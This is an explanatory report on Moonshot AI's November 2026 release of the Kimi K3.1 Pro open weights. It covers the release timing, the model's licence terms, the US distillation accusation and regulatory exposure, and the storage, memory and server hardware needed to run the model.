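# The release of the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights in November 2026: licence, hardware, ranking and risk

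## What Moonshot released, and in what order

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a large AI model that reads text and images and writes text. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched it on 23 October 2026 in its own apps and through a paid interface for programmers. On 4 November, the company put the model itself on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time, and can take into account around one million tokens at once, a limit called its context window. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one.

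K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, which means anyone may download its weights, though the licence may still set conditions. The weights are the full set of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has them, and machines large enough to hold them, can run the model without relying on Moonshot.

Most people who use a model do so through an app or an API, an interface that lets their programs send requests to a model on someone else's servers. The company that owns the servers receives every request and can change or withdraw the model. Users who download the weights have a copy on their own machines that stays the same until they alter it, but they have to find and pay for the machines.

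K3.1 Pro is also a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. Moonshot built it on Kimi K3, which has 896 experts. vLLM (2026), an open-source project for running models on servers, explains that K3 selects 16 of them for each token and adds some shared experts that process every token. The parameters used to process a token, called active parameters, make up less than 4 per cent of K3.1 Pro's total, which reduces the arithmetic for each token. The next token may use different experts, so the machines must have all 2.8 trillion parameters ready.

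### How K3.1 Pro differs from Kimi K3

Developers first pre-train a language model on a large amount of text, which teaches it to predict the next token. They then post-train it, here mostly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely.

Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, describes the new model as a version of K3 post-trained with substantially more computing power. The reinforcement learning covered hundreds of task domains jointly. To train at that scale, Moonshot reworked much of its infrastructure, including the sandboxes in which the model practises, the scheduling of its attempts and a shared platform for checking the quality of practice environments. The company reports gains in every domain and singles out coding, 3D creation and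 financial research.

K3.1 Pro is the same size as K3, which has 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters according to SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a technical guide from another project that makes serving software. PyTorchKR's *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, gives less rounded figures for K3 of 2.78 trillion and 104.2 billion.

K3.1 Pro can fairly be described as K3 with more post-training, but Moonshot made other changes too. PyTorchKR points out that the company removed hacking-related data from mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training, and infers that K3.1 Pro is probably more than the finished K3 with extra reinforcement learning. The architecture also changed slightly. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome), says Moonshot replaced some attention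 layers, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another.

Organisations that already run K3 should therefore expect to update their serving software as well as their weight files. If K3.1 Pro does better or worse than K3 on a task, the extra reinforcement learning is the most likely cause, but the difference cannot be attributed to it alone.

### The launch, the promise and the weights

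On 23 October Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on the chat site Kimi.ai, the desktop app Kimi Work, the coding tool Kimi Code and the Kimi API. It also released K3.1 Pro Highspeed, a version that runs two to three times as fast. In the announcement, Moonshot promised the full weights by 4 November. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model was on the API but was "not yet open weights". Moonshot released the weights on 4 November.

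Some reports give the dates as 24 October and 5 November because of time zones. Willison's note went up at 19:40 UTC on 23 October, which was 3:40 am on 24 October in Beijing. 问舟, who uses the later pair of dates, published at 8:00 am Beijing time on 5 November, which was midnight UTC and the afternoon of 4 November in California.

Moonshot had followed the same order with K3 in the summer. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, dates the K3 announcement to 16 July, based on Moonshot's blog index and post on X. Here too, another source gives a date one day later, with Krywko (2026) putting it on 17 July in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Before the release, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a placeholder page on Hugging Face, showed a countdown to 27 July and offered an email alert for when the files went up. The files went up late in the evening of 27 July, according to 北京日报's *月之暗面正式开源Kimi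 K3，人人都可下载部署* (2026), a report in the Beijing Daily.

| | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Launch in Moonshot's apps and API | 16 July 2026 | 23 October 2026 |
| Promised date for the weights | by 27 July | by 4 November |
| Weights published | 27 July | 4 November |
| Days from launch to weights | 11 | 12 |

Moonshot has kept this kind of promise twice, both times on the final day. Two cases are limited evidence, but they are a reason to treat the deadline for a later Kimi model as the likely date and not to plan on an earlier one.

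In reports from these intervals, "release" may not mean that the weights were available. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*, for example, is a notice about K3 from when Moonshot had released access to a service but not yet the weights.

### What users could do in the meantime

Between 23 October and 4 November, anyone with an account could use K3.1 Pro. Willison tried it over the API on the first day at each of its three reasoning levels, which set how much the model works through a problem before answering. The testing company Artificial Analysis published a score the same day. The API was enough for an organisation to start checking whether the model could handle the organisation's own tasks.

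Until the weights were released, outsiders could not examine the parameters, train the model further on their own data, run it on their own machines or hire another company to host a copy. Anyone whose rules forbid sending documents to an outside server could not try the model on those documents. The same limits had applied to K3 from 16 to 27 July. TechNode's *Moonshot AI to make Kimi K3 available for public download* (2026) reports that the release of K3's weights let developers download the model, modify it and host it independently.

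The weights also let a second tester run the same questions on a fixed copy of the model and control its settings. A score from October describes Moonshot's service as it ran in the week of the test, with whatever settings the company had chosen.

vLLM reports that during the July interval, selected partners were already trying out K3 with the software due for release, after both Moonshot and the vLLM side had approved them. Something similar probably happened in the autumn. 东方财富网's *阿里云超节点Day0适配Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), a short item on a Chinese financial site, reports that Alibaba Cloud announced on 5 November that it had the K3.1 Pro weights working on its own large server system, with both vLLM and SGLang. Huawei also announced support for two of its systems, according to TechNode. Such work is hard to finish within hours of a public download, so these companies very likely had technical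 details, and perhaps the weights, in advance.

### Why the weights came later

Moonshot gave no reason for the 4 November deadline when it announced it, though it had given one for K3. In its July launch post, *Kimi K3*, the company wrote that it was working with inference partners (businesses that run models for others) and the maintainers of open-source software to align technical details and make the rollout reliable.

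The vLLM team says it proposed separating the announcement from the release of the weights, and Moonshot agreed. The team argues that a model company is still settling its products, evaluations, safety work and commercial launch in the last days before an announcement. If the weights and the software to run them must come out at the same moment, volunteers and partner firms have to work to a deadline that keeps changing. A gap lets the company freeze the final version of the model, gives the software project a stable period for testing and tuning, and gives the public a date instead of "coming soon".

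Serving software such as vLLM saves work by reusing earlier processing when two requests begin with the same text. K3 stores its record of earlier text in an unusual form, so the vLLM team had to change the core of its program before this reuse worked properly. Parts of the system were still in final validation five days before the July deadline.

Good evidence suggests that the October interval served the same purpose. K3.1 Pro's altered attention layers required new code, and vLLM announced support for the model from the day the weights were released. The vLLM team had also urged companies to adopt the two-step release as a general practice. However, K3.1 Pro is much closer to K3 than K3 was to the models before it, so one might have expected a shorter wait than K3's, but it was a day longer.

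Moonshot may also have a commercial motive for the wait. Until the weights are out, customers who want the model have to buy it from Moonshot, so twelve days of exclusivity have some value. The vLLM account is compatible with this, since it counts the commercial launch among the things a company needs time for. But events in July suggest that the value is limited. Krywko reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3, because demand had outrun its computing capacity. A company short of capacity gains less from keeping competitors away. It may even want other hosts to take some of the load, though that bears on why Moonshot publishes weights at all rather than why it waits eleven or twelve days. Moonshot mentioned neither sales nor spare capacity when it gave its reason in July.

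### What was in the November release

The November release is a Hugging Face repository, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. It holds the weight files, a model card (a page that describes a model and its use) and Moonshot's own licence, whose conditions matter to some commercial users. It also contains custom code, and users who follow the standard loading instructions run this code as trusted. An organisation with strict security rules will want to read the code first, or load the model through serving software that has its own implementation. Moonshot offers Highspeed separately, as a service, and the speed of a downloaded copy of K3.1 Pro depends on the user's own hardware and software.

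The July release was broader. *Kimi K3开放日*, a statement Moonshot issued under its Chinese name, 月之暗面, listed the K3 weights, a technical report and three pieces of K3's training infrastructure. These were MoonEP, which handles communication between chips when experts are spread across many of them; FlashKDA, which speeds up K3's form of attention; and AgentEnv, a sandbox system in which models can practise tasks in large numbers. FlashKDA was already public, so only MoonEP and AgentEnv were new. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* also says the report and code were released with the weights.

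For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot promised a date only for the weights, whereas in July it had also announced a technical report. TechNode's account of the November release doesn't mention a new report either. The K3 report is therefore still the natural source on the design of the base the two models share. It covers the architecture, the post-training methods and results on nearly 20 internal test sets, but it dates from three months before K3.1 Pro, so it doesn't cover the later training or the replaced attention layers.

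Neither release includes the training data. NVIDIA notes on its K3 page that Moonshot's model card does not disclose the specific pre-training datasets or how the company collected and labelled them. K3.1 Pro starts from the same pre-training, so the same information is missing for it. The repository also lacks the practice tasks from hundreds of domains, which account for most of what is new in K3.1 Pro. Outsiders can run such tasks in AgentEnv, but they would have to write their own.

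For this reason "open-weight" describes K3.1 Pro better than "open-source", the term in many headlines. A user can run the model, study it and train it further. Without the training data, nobody outside Moonshot can repeat the training from scratch or check the data for questions from public tests.

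## What the licence permits, and what governments restrict

Anyone can download K3.1 Pro, but the right to use it comes from a licence that Moonshot AI wrote itself. The licence field on the model's repository page, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, is "kimi-k3.1-pro", so the model has a separate licence from K3, which Moonshot AI published in July under the Kimi K3 License.

The K3 licence is the closest guide to the K3.1 Pro licence. Gigazine, a Japanese technology news site, reports that K3.1 Pro has a threshold of $20 million in combined revenue over 12 consecutive months, which matches the K3 text. Moonshot could still have changed a definition, an exemption or the name that large products must display, so it is safer for anyone with money at stake to compare the K3 clauses line by line with the licence file in the K3.1 Pro repository before relying on them.

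### How the terms tightened between K2 and K3

Moonshot released its earlier model Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a modified MIT licence. The standard MIT licence lets people do almost anything with a program as long as they keep the copyright notice. Moonshot added one paragraph, which requires very large commercial products to show the name "Kimi K2" on screen. ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of licence texts, reproduces the K2 version as *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* and still classes it as permissive.

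A year later, Moonshot stopped calling its licence "modified MIT" and added a condition for large businesses that sell access to models, as Willison (2026) pointed out in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. It also added two exemptions that K2's display requirement had lacked.

| | Kimi K2 licence (July 2025) | Kimi K3 licence (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic grant | Use, copy, modify, distribute, sell | The same, with running and fine-tuning named |
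| Display of the model's name | Above 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue | Same thresholds |
| Separate agreement with Moonshot | None | For model-as-a-service businesses, above $20 million group revenue in 12 months |
| Exemptions | None | Internal use; access through Moonshot or its certified partners |
| Duty to obey applicable law | Not stated | Stated |

### The K3 licence, clause by clause

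The licence opens with a grant about as broad as the MIT licence's. At no charge, anyone who obtains a copy of the model may use, modify, publish, sublicense, sell and fine-tune it (train it further on other data). The grant covers the weights, configuration files, code and documentation. It does not prohibit specific uses, such as weapons or surveillance, or the training of other models on K3's answers.

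Clause 1 requires anyone who passes on the model or a substantial part of it to include the copyright notice and the licence text. It also requires users to comply with applicable laws, so a user who defied a future government ban would breach the licence as well.

Clause 2 deals with "model as a service". The licence defines this as giving a third party access to a language model's inference (its ordinary running) or fine-tuning, in a way that allows "meaningful control" over the inputs, parameters or training data. Its example is an API. The definition excludes end-user products in which the model works solely inside specific features or harnesses (the programs around a model that supply its tools and instructions). It also excludes merely relaying requests to a model on someone else's servers.

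A licensee needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it or any affiliate runs a model-as-a-service business and the whole group's revenue from all sources exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. For example, if a hosting start-up earns $3 million a year from renting out models and its parent company earns $18 million from video games, their combined revenue is $21 million. The start-up must therefore sign an agreement before it uses K3 commercially, except for the uses exempted in clause 4.

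Read literally, the condition applies to more than companies that host Kimi models, because the group's model-as-a-service business need not offer Kimi at all. A software group that sells API access to its own model would need Moonshot's agreement before building K3 into an unrelated commercial product. Moonshot may not have intended this, but a cautious lawyer would have to assume that the literal reading applies.

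The licence also does not define "affiliate". Lawyers usually use the term for companies under common control, but a start-up with a large minority investor cannot tell from the text whether the investor's revenue counts. It is also unclear whether a company is still bound if its revenue passed $20 million and then fell.

Clause 3 keeps the display duty from K2, with "Kimi K3" as the name to show. The duty applies at $20 million a month in revenue from the product that uses the model, equivalent to $240 million a year. Clause 2 requires an agreement at $20 million a year in revenue from the entire group, so a company can need an agreement long before it has to display the name.

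Clause 4 exempts internal use from both conditions, along with use through Moonshot's own products or its certified inference partners. Use counts as internal only if third parties receive none of the software, its outputs or its underlying capabilities. Many companies buy a model to produce text or code for customers, which on a strict reading is not internal use.

Under clause 5, Moonshot provides the model and its outputs "as is", with no warranty that they work or that they don't infringe anyone's rights, and accepts no liability for damage. The licence names no governing law or court, so the parties to a dispute would first have to settle where to hold it.

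### Four kinds of user

If K3.1 Pro's terms follow K3's, a university lab can download the weights, study them, fine-tune them and publish its findings without paying or asking permission. If its papers show the model's outputs to third parties, the work would fall outside the internal-use exemption, but the lab doesn't need an exemption if the university runs no model-as-a-service business. If the lab publishes its fine-tuned weights, it must include the notice and the licence.

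How the licence applies is less certain for a university that also offers an API to outside researchers. Many universities take in far more than $20 million a year, and the text leaves open whether a non-profit service is a "business". Even for such a university, clause 2 restricts only commercial purposes, so ordinary academic research could continue.

Internal use is the safest commercial use of the model. A bank that runs it to search its own files and draft memos for staff is exempt whatever its size. If the bank's staff send customers letters that the model drafted, the exemption arguably no longer applies, because the outputs have reached third parties. But the bank still doesn't meet the condition in clause 2, because it sells no access to models. A large cloud company does sell such access, so if its engineers use K3 to write code that ships to customers, a literal reading of the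 licence requires an agreement with Moonshot. The company could answer that the code became its own work once an engineer had reviewed it, but the licence doesn't settle the point.

A product with a feature built on the model, such as contract summaries, also needs no agreement as long as customers use the model only through that feature and no other part of the maker's group sells model access. Once the product passes 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, its maker has to show the model's name. K3's licence replaced "Kimi K2" with "Kimi K3", so the maker of a K3.1 Pro product should check which name the new licence requires.

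General chat assistants are harder to classify. Their users can type whatever they like, which gives them some control over the inputs, and a chat window may or may not count as a "specific feature". Products that let customers write their own standing instructions or fine-tune the model come even closer to offering the model as a service. A company with such a product and group revenue near $20 million would do well to get a written answer from the email address the licence gives for questions.

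A hosting company above the threshold clearly must sign an agreement with Moonshot before it offers the model. The licence sets no price or standard terms for that agreement, and it doesn't oblige Moonshot to agree to one. There is also no grace period, so a smaller host whose revenue is growing should start talks well before it reaches $20 million.

Customers who use a model through a host must also follow that host's terms. Databricks, a data and AI company that offers Kimi models, forbids its customers to use the models or their output to build anything that competes with Kimi. The K3 licence has no such ban, so a customer could train a rival model on Kimi's answers using downloaded weights but not through Databricks.

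### Why "open source" is disputed

Moonshot uses the term "open-weight" in its launch post for K3.1 Pro and in its K3 model card. Willison credits the company with consistently avoiding "open source" when it describes K3.

The non-profit Open Source Initiative maintains the definition of open source that most software developers recognise. Under that definition, a licence may not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of endeavour, and the standard example of such a field is business use. Clause 2 is very hard to reconcile with this definition because it requires one kind of business, above a certain revenue, to seek permission.

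K2's licence was a closer case. It didn't require anyone to get permission, and the Initiative had already approved another licence that required on-screen attribution, the Common Public Attribution License. The main objection to K2's licence was that its attribution requirement applied only to large companies.

In 2024 the Initiative added a definition for AI systems. Under it, people must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission. Developers must also release the training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Kimi K3 fails the permission requirement because of clause 2, and both K3 and K3.1 Pro fail the data requirement because their training data is undisclosed. Removing the revenue condition would therefore not make either model open source under this definition.

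"Open weights" is an accurate term for K3 because anyone can obtain the weights, even though the licence sets conditions on their use. Some users object to the term. In a discussion on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for K3, one argued that the model was "not even open weights" because larger companies need permission to serve it.

### The case for and against the revenue condition

Training a model of this size is expensive, and the company that pays for it is often not the one that earns money from the result. According to an analysis of the K3 licence in Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and geopolitics, any host could download a Kimi model before K3 and sell access to it without a deal with Moonshot. Moonshot earned money only through its own API, which had limited reach, while other companies collected part of the revenue.

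Openness has served Moonshot well. According to Interconnected, the company's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that Moonshot opened the later ones. Alibaba, by contrast, has tried keeping the most advanced version of its Qwen model closed. Moonshot is also short of computing capacity, and a revenue condition lets it use other hosts' machines and share in their income. Supporters can reasonably argue that this income makes further open releases more likely, though the licence does not commit Moonshot to any.

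Critics focus on the low threshold of $20 million. Interconnected calls it "comically low" and judges that almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Few small companies can afford to host a model this large, so few would benefit from falling below the threshold. One user in the Hugging Face discussion guessed that the hardware alone costs around $1 million, and pointed out that the licence counts revenue rather than profit, while hosts have high costs as well as high revenue.

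The condition may also weaken price competition, because a host that pays Moonshot a share has less room to undercut it. On the day Moonshot released K3's weights, Willison found seven providers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, and most charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. This is weak evidence, though, because hosts may copy the developer's price on the first day and compete later.

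Internal use is free for companies of any size, and most products with the model built in need no agreement, so the claim in the same discussion that "no company" can use the model without permission is wrong. The condition most affects people who wanted many independent hosts to choose from. For everyone else it is more like a fee that may raise the price they pay.

### What the White House accused Moonshot of

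Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot on 22 July 2026 of breaking US rules to build K3. The model had launched six days earlier, and its weights came out five days later. According to Quartz (2026), Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had copied from Fable, a model made by the US company Anthropic, and had acquired restricted servers in Thailand with Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips. US export controls ban the sale of those chips to China.

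The alleged copying is a form of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger one. Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had built an internal platform to distil US models on a large scale. According to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*, he added that the platform let the company switch quickly between access methods to avoid detection. He prefaced the charge with "We have information", so outsiders have to take it on trust.

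Noqta (2026) dates Fable's launch to 1 July, only 15 days before K3's. If that is right, Moonshot had little time to collect Fable's answers and train on them before K3 launched, although it could have done so late in post-training or between the launch and the release of the weights. The short interval makes it unlikely that Fable accounts for most of what K3 can do, but it does not refute the accusation that Moonshot copied from Fable.

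China's Ministry of Commerce answered for the government in a statement that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes as Beijing's first direct response. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry flatly denied that Chinese AI companies had distilled US models, and also argued that distillation is common practice in both countries. These arguments are somewhat in tension, since the second would matter most if the first were false. The ministry's denial does not replace an account from Moonshot of how it trained K3.

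Kratsios made the accusation three months before K3.1 Pro existed, but it still bears on the newer model because anything K3 learned from Fable would probably have carried over. Under clause 5 of the licence, a user of the model would have no warranty from Moonshot if Anthropic or anyone else brought a claim against them.

### What US action would mean for users

The accusation did not make it illegal to use the weights. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the Trump administration defended open-weight models the same week it accused Moonshot. Axios suggests that this distinction could allow action against particular Chinese companies without broad limits on open-weight models, which many US businesses and researchers use. Nvidia's chief executive opposed a ban, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build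 Kimi K3*. He has a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips used to run such models.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further than Kratsios. Noqta quotes him as warning that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for companies that distil US models on an industrial scale. The two measures would affect users very differently:

- The Entity List, which the Commerce Department keeps, restricts exports to the companies on it. A listing would make it harder for Moonshot to buy American technology, but would not in itself forbid an American to run a copy of K3.1 Pro.
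- Treasury sanctions can forbid Americans to do business with a company at all. A US host that pays Moonshot under a separate agreement would then have to stop.

The Commerce Department can also use its information and communications technology rule, known as the ICTS rule, to block transactions with companies from countries it regards as foreign adversaries. Interconnected argues that Moonshot's new licence makes both this power and sanctions easier to use. Before K3, a US host could serve a Kimi model without contacting Moonshot. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official and an expert on such controls, has argued that courts might treat a mere download as an exempt transfer of information. But the licence condition that brings Moonshot revenue involves a signed contract with payments, which is plainly a transaction that US officials could prohibit.

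Of the four kinds of user, the large host is the most exposed, and its customers could lose access at short notice. A company that runs downloaded weights for its own use has no contract for the government to block. Harrell's legal argument would also help such a company, though it is not a guarantee.

Congress has been working on related laws, mostly about chips. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a package of export control bills on 22 April 2026, including the MATCH Act and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. Committee approval is an early step, and hardware controls would not restrict who may download a model. Kratsios issued a memo on distillation on 23 April, so the administration's concern about it predates K3.

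When Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) described the company as under pressure from Washington and cited the July accusation. The Treasury and Commerce lists can change from one day to the next, so a US organisation should check both before it signs with Moonshot or puts the model into service, and a host's customers should have a second model ready.

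### Public bodies and the European Union

Some restrictions apply only to certain users. Texas, for example, bans some technologies from state government devices, and added the Chinese AI company DeepSeek to its list in January 2025. A lab at a public university may therefore face a ban that a private company in the same city does not. The lab would need to check whether the ban covers downloaded weights as well as apps.

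The EU's AI Act puts most of the duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, here Moonshot, rather than on companies that run it. Since August 2025, providers of new models have had to prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts some open-source models from some of these duties, but under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a licence does not qualify if certain uses require a separate commercial licence. Clause 2 of the K3 licence appears to impose such a requirement, so the dispute over whether the model is "open source" affects Moonshot's duties under the Act.

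These rules do not forbid European companies from using K3.1 Pro. A company that retrains the model heavily can become a provider itself, and the Commission's guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning of a model this large would stay far below that. Companies that build the model into products for sensitive purposes, such as hiring or credit scoring, have further duties under the Act, whichever model they use.

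Data protection law gives European users a reason to choose the weights over Moonshot's service. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app over its handling of personal data. A company that runs K3.1 Pro on its own servers sends no personal data to Moonshot, though it still needs a lawful basis for processing that data.

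## How much storage and memory the model needs

问舟 put the space needed to store K3.1 Pro at about 5.6 TB at 16 bits per parameter, or 1.4 TB at 4 bits. One TB (terabyte) is a trillion bytes, and a byte is eight bits. A parameter therefore takes two bytes at 16 bits and half a byte at 4 bits:

- 2.8 trillion parameters × 2 bytes = 5.6 TB
- 2.8 trillion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 TB

The download is about 1.56 TB. The AI hardware rental company Spheron reports in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) that K3.1 Pro is the same size as K3. The cloud provider Hyperstack downloaded K3 and measured its 96 weight files at 1,560.94 GB. The changed attention layers in K3.1 Pro could shift the total slightly, so it is worth checking that model's file list before buying disks.

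Some programs use units based on 1,024 rather than 1,000 and show the same files as 1.42 TiB. That number is close to the 1.4 TB estimate only by coincidence.

### Where the extra 160 GB comes from

Moonshot stores K3's experts in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, and everything else in BF16, a 16-bit format, according to Unsloth, a company that makes compressed versions of open-weight models. NVIDIA describes the same split.

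Four bits can represent only 16 values, too few to cover both very small and very large parameters. MXFP4 therefore groups parameters into blocks of 32 and gives each block an 8-bit scaling factor. To recover a parameter, the machine multiplies its 4-bit value by the block's factor. The factors add a quarter of a bit per parameter.

Moonshot's model card for K3 gives the dimensions needed to work out the size of each part. K3 has 93 layers, and all but one contain 896 experts each. An expert consists of three grids of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or about 33 million parameters. The 82,432 experts together have 2.72 trillion parameters. The whole model has 2.78 trillion, which leaves about 57 billion for everything else, including the attention layers, the shared experts and the part that processes images.

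| Part of K3 | Parameters | Storage | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.72 trillion | 4 bits each | 1,361 GB |
| Scaling factors for the experts | – | 8 bits per 32 parameters | 85 GB |
| Everything else | about 57 billion | 16 bits each | about 115 GB |
| Total | 2.78 trillion | | about 1,561 GB |

The estimated total matches Hyperstack's measurement, but it could be about 10 GB too high or too low because the parameter count is rounded to 2.78 trillion. The scaling factors and the 16-bit parts each account for about half of the excess over 1.4 TB.

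Hugging Face tags the K3.1 Pro repository as "8-bit precision", which could mislead someone planning storage. At 8 bits per parameter, the model would take 2.8 TB, so the tag can't describe most of the weights. It may refer to the activations (the intermediate results the model computes as it runs), which K3 handles in 8 bits.

The 5.6 TB figure matters little to most users. Moonshot prepared K3 for 4-bit storage during post-training using quantisation-aware training, which simulates rounding to 4 bits so that the model learns parameters that still work after it. The 4-bit files are therefore the full-quality model. Converting them to 16 bits would take more space without restoring any detail, though people who want to train the model further may need the larger format for their calculations.

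### Disk space, memory for the weights and memory for text

"1.4 TB" appears in discussions of K3.1 Pro as if it covered everything a machine needs, but there are three separate requirements.

The first is disk space for the files. Spheron recommends at least 1.7 TB free on each server, or one shared disk that all the servers can read. Disk space is the cheapest of the three, and the download is often the larger obstacle. Downloading 1.56 TB takes about three and a half hours at a steady 1 gigabit per second, or almost a day and a half at 100 megabits per second.

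The machine also needs fast memory to hold the weights while the model runs. Large models usually run on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic these models use and have their own very fast memory. Most are graphics processors (GPUs). A server normally has eight accelerators, and software can divide the weights among them. The weights take up this memory even when nobody is using the model.

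Finally, the model needs working memory for the text it is processing. This memory grows with the number of simultaneous users and, in some layers, with the length of each text. According to Spheron, Moonshot hasn't published an exact figure per token. Spheron suggests allowing well over 100 GB beyond the weights for several long conversations at once, a rule of thumb based on older Kimi models with shorter context windows.

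### Why only 104 billion active parameters still need all the memory

A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. K3.1 Pro therefore needs about 208 billion operations per token. Using all 2.8 trillion parameters would take 5.6 trillion, so the mixture-of-experts design cuts the arithmetic by a factor of about 27.

Using only 16 experts per token doesn't cut storage, because the router, the small part of each layer that picks the experts, makes a new choice for every token. If it chose independently each time and used all the experts equally often, a layer would have used about 610 experts after 64 tokens, more than two thirds of them, and about 750 after 100. Real choices are less random, but Moonshot trained K3 to spread the work evenly among its experts, so no large group of them goes unused.

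If a busy server is generating tokens for 64 people at once, their requests together need most of the experts in every layer within a fraction of a second. The server therefore can't keep just a few popular experts in memory and fetch the others as needed.

Experts also make up less of the active parameters than the description "16 of 896" suggests. The 16 experts chosen in each of 92 layers contain about 49 billion parameters in total, and the other 55 billion or so belong to parts that process every token. K3 stores those parts at 16 bits, so they account for about 111 of the 137 GB of weights that the machine reads to produce one token. This matters for people who try to run the model from a disk.

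### How the attention layers use memory

In an ordinary full-attention layer, the model stores two sets of numbers for each token: a key, which helps later tokens find it, and a value, which holds the information they can take from it. For each new token, the layer does the following:

1. It computes a query, which represents what the new token is looking for.
2. It compares the query with the key of every earlier token and gives each a score.
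3. It adds up the earlier values, with more weight on those that scored highly.

The stored keys and values are called the key–value cache. If a text is ten times longer, the cache is ten times larger and each new token takes ten times as many comparisons. Processing the whole text takes about a hundred times as many comparisons.

K3 limits this memory use by applying full attention in only 24 of its 93 layers. These are every fourth layer and the last one, according to SemiAnalysis. They also compress their keys and values to make the cache smaller. The other 69 layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which summarises the earlier text in a fixed-size block of numbers called a state. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on another model that uses KDA, explains how the state changes. For each new token, the layer looks up what the state already holds under that token's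 key, compares it with the new value and writes in the difference. Older information gradually fades, at rates that differ between parts of the state.

A KDA layer's state is a lossy summary of earlier text, so K3 relies on its full-attention layers to recall that text exactly. In *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), vLLM estimates that one KDA layer's state takes about as much memory as a full-attention layer's cache for a few thousand tokens. KDA can therefore use more memory than full attention for a short question, but it uses hundreds of times less for a text of a million tokens.

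Servers need additional memory to save earlier work for reuse. A full-attention layer keeps a separate entry for each token, so the server can return to any point in the text. A KDA layer overwrites its state as it processes the text, so the server has to save copies of that state at the points it may return to. vLLM saves a copy at the end of each prompt, where the next turn of a conversation usually continues, and can save more at regular intervals, such as every 32,000 tokens.

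### What changed in K3.1 Pro

The new attention layers in K3.1 Pro use gated sparse attention, which takes fewer computing resources to process long texts. K3 had 24 full-attention layers, and 问舟 writes that the new layers replaced 部分 ("some" or "part") of them, but doesn't say how many.

Sparse attention changes the second step in the list above. The layer first uses a quick, approximate method to pick out the earlier tokens or passages most likely to matter, then makes the full comparison only with those. If a layer keeps 2,000 tokens out of a million (an example, not Moonshot's setting), the next token needs 500 times fewer full comparisons. Over the whole text, the layer makes about 2 billion full comparisons instead of 500 billion. The real saving is smaller because the selection also takes computation.

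Sparse attention reduces computation more than it reduces memory use. Any earlier passage might be relevant to a later token, so most designs keep the whole key–value cache and read only part of it at a time. Some designs also compress or discard parts of the cache, but until someone measures K3.1 Pro's memory use, it is unclear whether it needs less than K3. The change could also reduce quality, because a sparse-attention layer can't use a relevant passage that its selection misses. Any remaining full-attention layers can still find the passage, so the risk depends partly on whether Moonshot replaced some or all of them.

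"Gated" means that a learned control turns a layer's attention output up or down. Without a gate, models tend to put a lot of attention on the first token whether or not it is useful. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent. K3's full-attention layers already had gates, so the sparse selection is the new part.

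### Which servers can hold the weights

The table compares the memory of common machines with the 1,561 GB of weights. The H100 and H200 are older NVIDIA accelerators, while the B200, B300 and GB200 belong to the newer Blackwell generation.

| Accelerators | Total fast memory | Left after loading the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × H100 (one server) | 640 GB | Does not fit |
| 8 × H200 (one server) | 1,128 GB | Does not fit |
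| 8 × B200 (one server) | 1,536 GB | 25 GB too little |
| 8 × B300 (one server) | 2,304 GB | 743 GB |
| 16 × H200 (two servers) | 2,256 GB | 695 GB |
| 16 × B200 (two servers) | 3,072 GB | 1,511 GB |
| 32 × H100 (four servers) | 2,560 GB | 999 GB |
| 72 × GB200 (one rack) | 13,392 GB | 11,831 GB |

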